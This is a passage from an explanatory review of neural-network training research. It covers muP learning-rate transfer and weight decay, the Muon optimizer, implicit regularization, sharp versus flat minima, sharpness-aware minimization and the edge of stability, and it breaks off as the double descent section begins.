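The largest documented use is at Kakao, a South Korean technology company. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. This kind of model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so it uses only 17 billion parameters per token. In trials that widened smaller models up to eight times, the best learning rate changed with width under the standard setup but stayed the same under muP.

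muP doesn't cover the length of training, so Kim and colleagues measured that effect. They trained a small model at five learning rates, found the best one at various points in training, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of rate and tokens. They then extended the line to 10 trillion tokens. The trial runs took about 1% as much computation as the final run. Training was stable, but nobody trained the full model at other rates, so nobody knows how close the chosen one was to the best.

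### Weight decay takes over

Kosson and colleagues tested whether muP works for the reason its derivation gives. The calculation for one unit assumed that each step lines up with the inputs while the existing weights do not. To check this, they defined alignment for a layer with weights W and inputs X as

α_W = ‖WX‖ / (‖W‖‖X‖)

and the alignment of a step, α_ΔW, in the same way. The relative change in the layer's output Y is then

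‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (α_ΔW/α_W) · ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

Under muP's assumptions, α_ΔW doesn't depend on the width n and α_W is about 1/√n, so the ratio α_ΔW/α_W grows as √n. The relative size of each step has to shrink as 1/√n to compensate, so a network 16 times wider needs relative steps a quarter as large.

Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio while training Llama-style language models and found that it matched the assumptions only at the start. It soon fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, steps of the same relative size had the same effect at every width, so muP's smaller steps in wide networks were a mistake.

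One cause was that the calculation for one unit used a single example, while a real step averages the contributions of many tokens. A token's own contribution lines up perfectly with its input. Each other token's contribution lines up with that input only by chance, which makes it weaker by a factor of √n in a layer with n inputs. If the tokens are unrelated, B of these weaker contributions together are about √B times as strong as one, so they dominate when the batch is much larger than the width. Kosson and colleagues used batches of 1,048,576 tokens and layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so by this estimate the other tokens outweighed a token's own contribution by at least 13 to 1. Early in training, different tokens push the weights in similar directions, which keeps the step aligned for a while.

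As training goes on, the sum of recent steps replaces the random starting weights. The resulting weights can line up with the inputs about as well as a new step does.

Learning rates still transferred well in many experiments, and Kosson and colleagues traced this to weight decay. Language models usually train with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU

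Here λ sets the weight decay and U is Adam's normalized gradient, with entries of about 1. Take a matrix with P entries. If the steps are roughly at right angles to the weights, each one adds about η²P to ‖W‖², and the decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

‖W‖² ≈ ηP/(2λ)

Each step has length η√P, so its relative size at that point is

‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ ≈ √(2ηλ)

Once the weights reach this balance, only the product of learning rate and weight decay matters. (Whether weight decay also limits overfitting is a separate question.)

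An engineer who divides η by 16 can therefore either leave λ alone or multiply it by 16. Leaving it alone makes the relative steps a quarter as large, as muP's theory requires. Multiplying it by 16 keeps them the same size, which cancels muP's adjustment. Engineers call the second option independent weight decay, and at least four earlier papers had found that learning rates transfer well only with it. Kosson and colleagues found the same in models of up to a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, where the version that followed muP's theory throughout training did worse than the one with independent weight decay.

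What muP still contributes is a gentler start. Compare two networks of the same width, one with settings η and λ and the other with η/m and mλ. They end up taking relative steps of the same size, but the second begins with steps only 1/m as large. In the simplest case, the ratio between them after t steps is

s_t = 1/√(1 + (m² − 1)(1 − ηλ)^(2t))

With m = 16, η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1, the ratio rises from 1/16 to one half after about 5,600 steps. In real networks, the ratio reached one half sooner but followed a similar curve. In effect, muP with independent weight decay adds a second warmup.

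If muP's scaling helps mainly by acting as a warmup, a different warmup should be able to replace it. Kosson and colleagues tested this by removing the scaling. With an ordinary linear warmup, the learning rate transferred poorly across widths, even when the warmup took up half the run. They then multiplied the learning rate by an extra factor that grew exponentially from 1/16 to 1 over half the run. This transferred well, so the warmup's shape mattered more than its length. The replacement sometimes needed separate tuning and was a little less stable than muP at high learning rates. Image classifiers didn't need the extra warmup, though independent weight decay still helped.

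Kosson and colleagues still consider muP with independent weight decay a sound choice, and newer versions of muP also prescribe it. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) justifies the same rule differently, deriving that λ should grow in proportion to width because otherwise either the decay or the gradient would come to dominate each step.

### The embedding table and fitted curves

Kalra and Barkeshli looked for the part of muP that matters most. Their standard setup already scaled every layer's learning rate as 1/n, so it differed from muP in only four ways: the embedding table's learning rate, the normalization layers' learning rate, the output layer's initial variance, and the scaling of attention. They trained language models with all 16 combinations of these choices.

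Nearly all of muP's benefit came from how it sets the embedding table's learning rate. A standard setup that gave the table its full rate transferred about as well as muP, and muP with a lowered embedding rate became unstable. Without that change, the standard setup would cut the table's rate by a factor of 16 when the width grows from 256 to 4,096, which is unnecessary because the table involves no sum over the width. Both setups followed the 1/n rule for hidden layers, so this result doesn't contradict it.

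Kalra and Barkeshli also found that under muP, a slightly wrong learning rate did less harm as networks got wider. Weight decay made the loss easier to predict across widths, but when data grew in proportion to the model, it increased the harm from a wrong rate. This result is less favorable to weight decay than Kosson's.

The main rival to muP is a curve fitted to the best learning rates of small models. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared the two. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates and found that the best rate fell as

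N^−0.22 · D^−0.35

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. For muP, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and transferred its settings.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, once with the fitted learning rate and once with muP. The fitted rate gave better results at both sizes. After a further 100 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with muP. On a similar Chinese test, it scored 42.8% and 40.6%. The muP runs also depended on newer rules for weight decay and training length, so those rules may explain the worse results, rather than the rule for width.

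Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding table, the output layer, the hidden layers and the router, which assigns tokens to experts. Separate rates gave no real improvement over a single rate, which seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues' single rate fell more slowly as width grew. Their models grew in width and depth together, so the parameter count N grew roughly as the cube of the width n, and the fitted rate fell roughly as n^−0.67 instead of 1/n. The embedding table's rate would therefore have shrunk less.

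Architecture also affects how much muP is needed. Yang and colleagues had warned that some internal values grow out of control as standard networks get wider. Zhou and colleagues did not see this growth in their models, which normalize the vectors that attention compares, but it reappeared when they left that normalization out of the calculation. By adding the normalization, engineers had already removed part of the problem that muP was meant to solve.

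### When a rule works for another reason

muP has a stronger claim to have changed practice than most theories of deep learning. Yang and Hu derived the rules before anyone used them to tune a large model, the rules went beyond existing measurements, and developers have documented their use. Still, the central assumption about alignment fails for most of training. The baker who put the dough by the stove to let in friendly spirits was in a similar position, except that muP's inventors were partly right. They aimed to keep the change in each layer's output the same at every width, and Kosson's experiments support that aim. Their error was in how to achieve it late in training.

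Because of that error, engineers who followed the theory consistently would have left λ unchanged and got poor transfer on long runs. Others tried independent weight decay, kept it because it worked, and got good transfer years before anyone explained why.

A faulty explanation also makes it hard to know where a rule will stop working. Engineers usually check a muP setup by measuring whether the values inside the network stay the same size as it gets wider. Seo and colleagues applied this check to hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers, which process text in sequence and fall outside muP's theory. Every version of muP they tried failed the check, but the learning rate still transferred almost perfectly under plain muP. In all seven architectures they compared, the best rate was the same at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. Rules that other researchers had derived specifically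 for state-space layers did worse.

Chickering and colleagues found the reverse in grouped-query attention, a common design in which several attention heads share some of their weights. Plain muP passed the check, but the learning rate didn't transfer. Their corrected rule multiplies the learning rate for weights shared among r heads by (1 + √r)/2, which is 1.5 for groups of four. An engineer with a new architecture should therefore test transfer directly on a few small models before relying on it.

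Yang and colleagues had also argued that muP should be the only parameterization that allows transfer across widths. Kosson and colleagues cite later experiments by Everett and others in which standard starting weights, with a suitable learning rate for each layer, worked as well as muP or better.

### Adam and Shampoo as steepest descent

muP adjusts the size of Adam's steps to control how much each layer's output changes. The optimizer Muon controls this more directly by changing the step itself. The theory behind it starts from the observation that "the steepest way down" depends on how one measures distance.

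Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, write the choice of a step ΔW for a weight matrix with gradient G as minimizing

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2)‖ΔW‖²

where λ is now a penalty on large steps, not weight decay. The first term is the expected change in loss, and the second stops the step from growing without limit. The result depends on the norm ‖·‖, the measure of a step's size:

| Measure of size | Direction of the step | Related optimizer |
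|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared entries | −G | Gradient descent |
| Largest entry | −sign(G) | Adam |
| Largest stretch of any vector (spectral norm) | −UVᵀ | Shampoo |

Adam fits this scheme only without its running averages. It then divides each gradient entry g by √g², which leaves the sign. Shampoo is an older optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. A variant of it won one track of a 2024 competition for training algorithms. Without its running sums, Shampoo's step is

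(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4)

Like any matrix, the gradient G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V each contain directions at right angles to one another and Σ contains the strength of each direction, called its singular value. Substituting this into Shampoo's formula cancels Σ and leaves UVᵀ. The resulting step keeps every direction in the gradient but sets each strength to 1. This is called orthogonalizing the gradient.

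A small example shows the difference. Suppose the gradient is

G = [5 4; 4 5]

with the semicolon separating the rows. It has one direction of strength 9, in which both inputs move together, and one of strength 1, in which they move apart. Gradient descent keeps the ratio of 9 to 1. Taking signs gives [1 1; 1 1], which has strengths of 2 and 0, so the weaker direction disappears. Orthogonalizing gives [1 0; 0 1], with a strength of 1 in both.

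Bernstein and Newhouse justify the spectral norm with a bound. For a linear model with squared loss and suitably scaled inputs, they prove that

L(W + ΔW) ≤ L(W) + ⟨∇L, ΔW⟩ + ½(d_in/d_out)‖ΔW‖²

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs and the norm is the spectral one. The orthogonalized step, at the right length, makes the right-hand side as small as possible. A deep network isn't a linear model, so this motivates the step without proving that it is best for language models.

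### From the theory to Muon

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, built an optimizer around this step. For each hidden weight matrix, Muon keeps a running sum of gradients, orthogonalizes it and moves the weights:

M ← βM + G

O ← orthogonalize(M)

W ← W − ηO

Computing U and V exactly at every step would be slow. Muon instead divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result X, and repeats

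X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

five times. This uses only matrix multiplication, which modern processors do very quickly. It leaves U and V alone and changes each singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.01 ends at 0.70. The two began a factor of ten apart and finish almost equal, which is close enough in practice, even though neither reaches exactly 1. Embeddings and other parameters that aren't hidden matrices train with AdamW.

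It is hard to say how much of Muon's design came from theory, because theory and experiment developed together among the same few people. Descent under the spectral norm dates from at least 2015, when other researchers used it for simpler models, and Shampoo followed in 2017. Bernstein and Newhouse published their account in September 2024, the same year as Muon. Both are among Muon's co-authors, and they thank Jordan in their paper. The theory identified Shampoo's central step and gave a reason to use it without the rest of Shampoo. It didn't determine the three coefficients, the five repetitions or the use of momentum, and Bernstein and Newhouse call the exact role of running averages an open problem.

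The spectral norm is also relevant to transferring learning rates across widths. Every singular value of O is about 1, so a step of ηO changes a layer's output by at most about η times the length of its input, regardless of the layer's width or how well the step aligns with the input. Jordan and colleagues therefore say that engineers shouldn't need to retune the learning rate as a model grows. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid the shifting alignment that undermined muP's derivation, which could also explain why Muon needs less warmup.

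Many engineers use a version of Muon without this property. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, multiplied the step for an m × n matrix by 0.2√max(m, n) to make the step's entries about as large as AdamW's. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library that now includes Muon, engineers can then reuse the learning rate and weight decay tuned for AdamW. But for a square matrix the multiplier is 3.2 at width 256 and 12.8 at width 4,096, so the largest possible change in output again grows with width. Kim and colleagues, who trained Kakao's model with Muon, made the learning rate for most of its hidden matrices proportional to 1/width, as muP does for Adam.

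### Savings and use in large models

The first evidence for Muon came from speed contests. Muon cut the record time for training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one processor from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds, and it improved the speed record for training the smallest GPT-2 model by a factor of 1.35. Contestants tune their entries heavily for one task, so these gains might not have carried over to large models.

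Moonshot tested that by training Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters (3 billion active per token), on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot added weight decay along with the new step size and concluded that Muon could replace AdamW for large-scale pretraining. Muon did no better than AdamW when Moonshot used it only to fine-tune a publicly available model. *First instalment the Muon Optimizer tutorial series*, a forum post, reports that Moonshot then used a variant called MuonClip for a trillion-parameter Kimi model.

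*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on 30-billion-parameter models trained on 3 trillion tokens and 72-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion. At the usual batch size, Muon did as well as AdamW or better. Muon kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not, so its advantage is greatest for developers who want to spread training over many processors. The models with state-space layers trained better when AdamW was still used for some of those layers' weights.

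The extra computation is small in principle. *Dion* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.5% for a training run the size of Llama 3's largest model. Existing software added more than that because processors duplicated some of each other's work.

In October 2025, Kosson and colleagues still called AdamW the most common optimizer for language models. By July 2026, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) described a shift toward Muon as the main optimizer. Theorists are still working out why Muon does well. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives, for a simplified model of memory, that loss falls faster with more data under Muon than under plain gradient descent, and confirms this in a language model of about 100 million parameters. The comparison does not include AdamW, which is the alternative developers consider.

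Apte proposes multiplying Muon's weight decay by the current learning rate divided by its peak, so that the decay fades as the rate falls. Constant decay keeps pulling the weights toward zero, so training can settle away from the lowest loss. For example, for a single weight w with loss (a/2)(w − c)², gradient descent with constant decay λ ends at ac/(a + λ) instead of c. Apte proves that with the proposed change, this pull vanishes in the long run if the learning rate falls toward zero in a suitable way.

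In Apte's largest experiment, a model with 932 million parameters reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30% fewer. The proof doesn't strictly apply to that run, which was finite and ended with the learning rate at a tenth of its peak. Defazio had already proposed the same rule for a different reason, to counteract gradients that grow late in training. That reason doesn't apply to Muon, which discards the gradient's size at every step.

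## Implicit regularization and flat minima

The theories of batch size, learning rate and width mostly concern how quickly training lowers the loss, but a network also has to work on data it wasn't trained on. Many networks have more parameters than training examples, so they can fit the examples in countless ways, some of which would be useless on new data. Implicit regularization is the tendency of the training procedure itself, without a penalty in the objective, to reach some solutions rather than others. If theorists knew which solutions a procedure tends to reach, engineers could strengthen that tendency on purpose.

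### Networks that can memorize their data

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, made the problem hard to ignore with a simple experiment. They took the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and gave every photograph a random label. A picture of a cat might now count as a truck. Nothing in the pictures predicts such labels, so a network can fit them only by memorizing. They trained the same network of 1.65 million parameters on both versions, with no explicit regularization:

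| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would score 10%. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on the true labels and required no changes to the settings. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

Older theory bounds the gap between training and test error by measuring how wide a range of functions a type of network can fit. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well, on a scale from 0 to 1, the networks can match labels chosen by coin flips. These networks match them almost perfectly, so the measure is close to 1 and the bound allows any test error. The measure is also the same for both rows of the table, because it depends on the network and the images but not the labels.

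The usual regularizers don't explain why the networks generalize. Weight decay and random cropping raised accuracy on real labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small part of the total. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, where removing every regularizer cut accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) adds that networks that have perfectly memorized the same random labels still give substantially different answers on new images. The training data therefore doesn't fully determine what a network does on other inputs, which also depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

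### The smallest solution and the widest margin

Zhang and colleagues worked out the effect of the procedure for a linear model. Suppose it has more weights than there are examples. With the examples as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in y, an exact fit means

Xw = y

which has infinitely many solutions. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one example x and its prediction error e:

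w ← w − ηex

Every step is a multiple of a training input. If w starts at zero, it therefore always remains a sum of such multiples, w = Xᵀα for some list of coefficients α. Any other exact solution can be written as w + v, where Xv = 0. Then w · v = αᵀXv = 0, so the two are at right angles and

‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖²

When many weight vectors fit the data in a linear model, gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest one. For instance, with a single training example x = (1, 2) and target 5, the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit, with lengths of 5, 3.16 and 2.24. Gradient descent from zero can move only along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at (1, 2), the shortest solution. From a different starting point, it would stop at the solution nearest to that point.

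Soudry and others, cited by Simon and colleagues, found a related result for classification. The usual loss is log(1 + e^−m), where m is an example's margin, its score in favor of the correct class. This loss never reaches zero, so if a flat boundary can separate the classes, the weights keep growing and only their direction matters. Each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about e^−m. If two examples have margins of 5 and 10, the closer one pulls about 150 times as hard. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. The examples closest to the boundary eventually determine its direction, and it turns toward the position that leaves the widest gap on either side.

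A preference for solutions with a small norm can be enough for good results. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear model on a large set of fixed features to handwritten digits, choosing the exact fit with the smallest norm. It misclassified only 1.2% of new digits, and adding weight decay didn't help. But the norm was a poor predictor of accuracy. When they preprocessed the images, it rose from about 220 to 390 while the error fell by half.

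Both results describe what gradient descent already does to linear models, so engineers had nothing to change. They also rule out flatness as the reason some solutions are better in this setting, because a linear model's squared loss has the same curvature at every exact solution.

### Large batches and sharp minima

In deep networks, curvature differs between solutions. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima should work better on new data. Rounding the weights at a flat minimum to a few digits does no harm, so the solution takes less information to describe, and solutions with short descriptions tend to generalize.

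Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used this idea to explain why networks trained with large batches often did worse on new data. They trained six networks, each with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was usually similar. To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the final weights for the highest loss:

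100 × (max L(θ + δ) − L(θ)) / (1 + L(θ))

where no weight θᵢ could change by more than 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1). Four of the networks gave these averages:

| Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
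| CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they settle in a flat one, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this.

The association is strong but doesn't establish the cause. Large batches made the digit network about 170 times sharper and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while the CIFAR-100 network became 33 times sharper and lost more than 5 points, though the digit network had less accuracy to lose. Keskar and colleagues also tried several remedies, including data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The remedies narrowed the accuracy gap, but the minima stayed relatively sharp. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) found the same association in a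 small rerun, with 11.8 times the curvature and a gap of 1.61 points.

A batch ten times larger also means a tenth as many updates for the same amount of data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributed the generalization gap between large and small batches to this shortage of updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), making up the missing updates could remove the gap completely. Goyal's linear rule instead removed it by raising the learning rate, for batches of up to 8,192 images. These results imply that large batches don't always lead to worse solutions.

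In 2021, Geiping and colleagues removed the noise entirely by training on full batches. They added explicit regularization and matched the accuracy of stochastic training. This result means that noise isn't the only way to reach a good solution, though it may be one.

### Making any minimum sharp

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) disputed the claim that flatness makes a network generalize. A ReLU outputs positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling the weights before it doubles its output, and halving the weights after it cancels the change. The rescaled network gives the same output as the original for every input, but its loss has a different curvature.

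The smallest example has one input and two positive weights, a and b, so that the output for a positive input x is abx. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1. The loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

and every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. The largest curvature at such a point is a² + b². With a = b = 1, it is 2. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is about 100, although the two networks are the same function and must do equally well on new data.

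Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. Defining flatness as the volume of the connected low-loss region does not distinguish minima either, because that volume is infinite around every minimum of such a network.

This refutes the claim that low curvature is itself the reason a network generalizes. It leaves open the weaker claim that, among the networks training produces, flatter ones tend to generalize better. Training doesn't usually scale one layer up by ten and the next down by ten, and weight decay works against such rescaling. In the two-weight example, the sum of squared weights is also a² + b², so shrinking the weights leads back to the flattest version. Other researchers have since redefined sharpness to make it less sensitive to rescaling.

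### Sharpness-aware minimization

At Google, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the weaker claim into an optimizer. They cited a 2019 comparison of 40 measures, by Jiang and others, in which one based on sharpness had the highest correlation with generalization. They also proved a bound. With high probability,

loss on new data ≤ max L(θ + ε) + h(‖θ‖²/ρ²)

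where L is the training loss, the maximum covers every change ε of length at most ρ, and h is an increasing function. They replaced the last term with ordinary weight decay and trained the network to minimize

max L(θ + ε) + λ‖θ‖²

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so the optimizer, SAM, approximates it. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g and find the point a distance ρ uphill, θ + ρg/‖g‖.
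2. Compute the gradient at that point, and use it to update the original weights θ.

In a one-dimensional valley with loss ½Sθ², the ordinary gradient at a positive θ is Sθ. SAM uses the gradient at θ + ρ, which is larger by Sρ. This difference grows with the curvature S, so SAM tends to leave narrow valleys.

SAM computes two gradients for every update, which doubles the cost. Foret and colleagues therefore let standard training run for twice as many passes through the data. These are the error rates on ImageNet at equal cost:

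| Network | Standard, 200 passes | SAM, 100 passes | Standard, 400 passes | SAM, 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

With the smaller training budget, SAM did not improve the smallest network. Its advantage grew in the longer runs, where the two larger networks began to overfit under standard training. SAM also set records on several image benchmarks, sometimes by fine-tuning existing models.

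SAM's largest gains came on data with wrong labels. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 40% of CIFAR-10's training images, standard training reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labeled new images and SAM reached 93.4%. With 80% changed, standard training reached 26.2% and SAM reached 77.9%. SAM evidently made it harder for the network to memorize the wrong labels.

SAM is a clear case of an explanation leading to a new method. Foret and colleagues started from a claim about flatness and a bound. Someone tuning by trial and error probably would not have thought to move uphill on the loss before each update. SAM also found flatter solutions, and in one network the largest curvature fell from about 24 to 1.

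The version of sharpness-aware minimization that works best differs slightly from the one the theory describes. The bound concerns a single uphill step for the whole training set. In practice, each processor takes its own uphill step on its share of the batch, and accuracy improved as the shares got smaller. The algorithm also leaves out part of the true gradient to save time, and when Foret and colleagues put that part back, the results got worse.

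### Why SAM is rare in language-model pretraining

Developers have used SAM to fine-tune language models but hardly ever to pretrain them. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, found that it did slightly worse than AdamW for the same number of steps, despite using twice the computation. They trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter and measured the loss on new text:

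| Parameters | AdamW | SAM | Modified SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.63 |
| 43 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| 118 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | failed | 2.61 |

Their explanation is that a model can flatten its loss either by making its output scores depend more smoothly on its weights, as SAM's designers intended, or by becoming overconfident. A language model converts its scores into probabilities, and the curvature of the loss with respect to a token's score is p(1 − p), where p is that token's probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%, whether or not the token is correct.

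Singh and colleagues measured how much each route contributed to SAM's bias toward flatness. In image classifiers, the two contributions were comparable for most of training. In language models, the overconfidence route accounted for nearly all of the bias, and the two routes tended to work against each other. Their modified version of SAM removes the overconfidence route from the update and scales the uphill step with the same statistics as Adam.

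Among the 24-million-parameter models, SAM's solution had the lowest maximum curvature (2.7, compared with 10.6 for AdamW and 6.2 for the modified version) but the highest loss. This is the practical counterpart of Dinh's objection, because SAM lowered the measured sharpness without improving the model.

The modified version still takes twice as much computation per step. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the extra computation lowered the loss by 0.02. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, using it to train on twice as much text would lower the loss by about 0.07, though the comparison is rough because the formula comes from a different dataset. A developer with plenty of text has little reason to choose SAM.

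Language models are also less prone to the overfitting that SAM was meant to reduce. An image classifier may be trained on each picture hundreds of times and can memorize it, whereas pretraining often uses most of its text only once or a few times. In 2023, Vyas and colleagues tested gradient noise in single-pass training and found that it did not improve generalization. That fits how developers choose batch sizes for language models, which is by weighing training time against computation rather than by looking for flat minima.

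### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits sharpness even when there is no noise at all. Consider a valley with loss ½Sx². One step of gradient descent gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x

If S is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x jumps from one side of the valley to the other and lands farther from the bottom each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on S is 200. At S = 190 the factor is −0.9 and the jumps shrink. At S = 210 it is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is more than 100 times as far from the bottom as when it started.

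Textbook analyses assume that training keeps the sharpness below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that when real networks train on full batches, the sharpness rises steadily until it reaches this limit. The weights then oscillate and the loss rises for a while, but training doesn't diverge. The sharpness falls back below the limit, the oscillations shrink, and the cycle begins again. From then on the sharpness stays close to 2/η while the loss falls over the long run. Cutting the learning rate raises the limit, and the sharpness climbs to the new value.

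Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built on an explanation that Damian and others had published earlier. The explanation needs one more term than the usual approximation of the loss, because the curvature S itself varies from place to place. Let the weights be θ + xu, where u is the direction of greatest curvature and x is the current swing. The gradient there is about

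∇L(θ) + xSu + ½x²∇S(θ)

Over many swings, x averages to zero, so the middle term cancels. But x² is positive, so the last term remains and pushes the weights toward lower sharpness. Larger swings push harder, so the sharpness drops before training diverges.

Cohen and colleagues then stopped following the individual swings and modeled only the average path, which they call a central flow. In the simplest case, with one unstable direction, it is

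dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the average squared swing. While training is at the edge, S stays constant, and this determines σ²:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S)/‖∇S‖²

The average path is therefore ordinary descent with a penalty on sharpness, whose strength adjusts to hold S at 2/η. The predicted paths closely matched full-batch training on several practical architectures. A similar analysis showed that RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, adapts its steps to the local curvature and also drifts toward regions where it can take larger steps.

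Keskar and colleagues attributed flat minima to noise, but a high learning rate limits sharpness even without noise. The stochastic differential equation used to study small batches does not capture this effect. With a full batch, its noise term vanishes and the equation reduces to gradient flow, which describes training at the edge of stability poorly. The learning-rate limit might also help explain why Goyal's higher rates made large batches work, although nobody established that in those experiments.

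The derivation of central flows is informal and covers only full-batch training. Extending it to the small random batches that engineers use is still an open problem. There is also no full explanation of why sharpness rises in the first place. Whether the solutions on this path work better on new data is a separate question, which Simon and colleagues list as open.

Neither the edge of stability nor central flows is documented as part of the training recipe of a large model. Engineers already used high learning rates because they worked. Cohen and colleagues hope central flows will help people design new optimizers, but so far they have used the flows to explain existing ones.

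### Flatness and forgetting

The nearest thing to a new recipe concerns what happens after pretraining. Developers fine-tune a model on new tasks and often round its weights to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Both change the weights and can damage what the model has learned. If the weights move by Δ from a point where the gradient is close to zero, the loss on the original data rises by about

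½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a given change, half the curvature in that direction means half the damage. Dinh's objection has less force here. Fine-tuning and rounding move the actual weights, so the curvature with respect to those weights matters, even if another scaling would give the same function.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, using language models of 20 million to 150 million parameters. In one comparison, they fine-tuned two 60-million-parameter models on computer code until both had learned it equally well. Loss on the pretraining text rose by about 0.5 for the model pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 for the one pretrained with SAM. The SAM models often had a similar or slightly worse loss before fine-tuning. They still forgot less when compared with AdamW models that had the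 same loss at that point, so less thorough pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference.

They also tried two changes suggested by the edge of stability, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay at the end of training. Both reduced forgetting, even where the changes made the model worse before fine-tuning. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the best loss before fine-tuning, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest decay they tried, gave the best results afterward. A developer who tunes the schedule for pretraining loss alone would choose the wrong schedule for a model that needs a lot of fine-tuning.

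SAM's extra computation matters less if developers use the method only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with SAM for another 50 billion. Doubling the computation for that last stretch adds only a little over 1% to the whole run. Compared with the standard recipe, the model forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and lost 40% less performance when they rounded its weights to 4 bits. The results come from a university group working with small models, and no developer has yet reported using the method for a large one.

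## Double descent, grokking and lottery tickets

In statistics textbooks, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets more parameters. It first falls, because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises, because the model starts to fit the noise in its training examples. Networks that memorize their training data and still work well don't fit this curve. In 2019, Belkin, Hsu and others proposed extending it so that the error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again as the model grows. They called this double descent and reported it in small neural networks, decision trees and linear regression.

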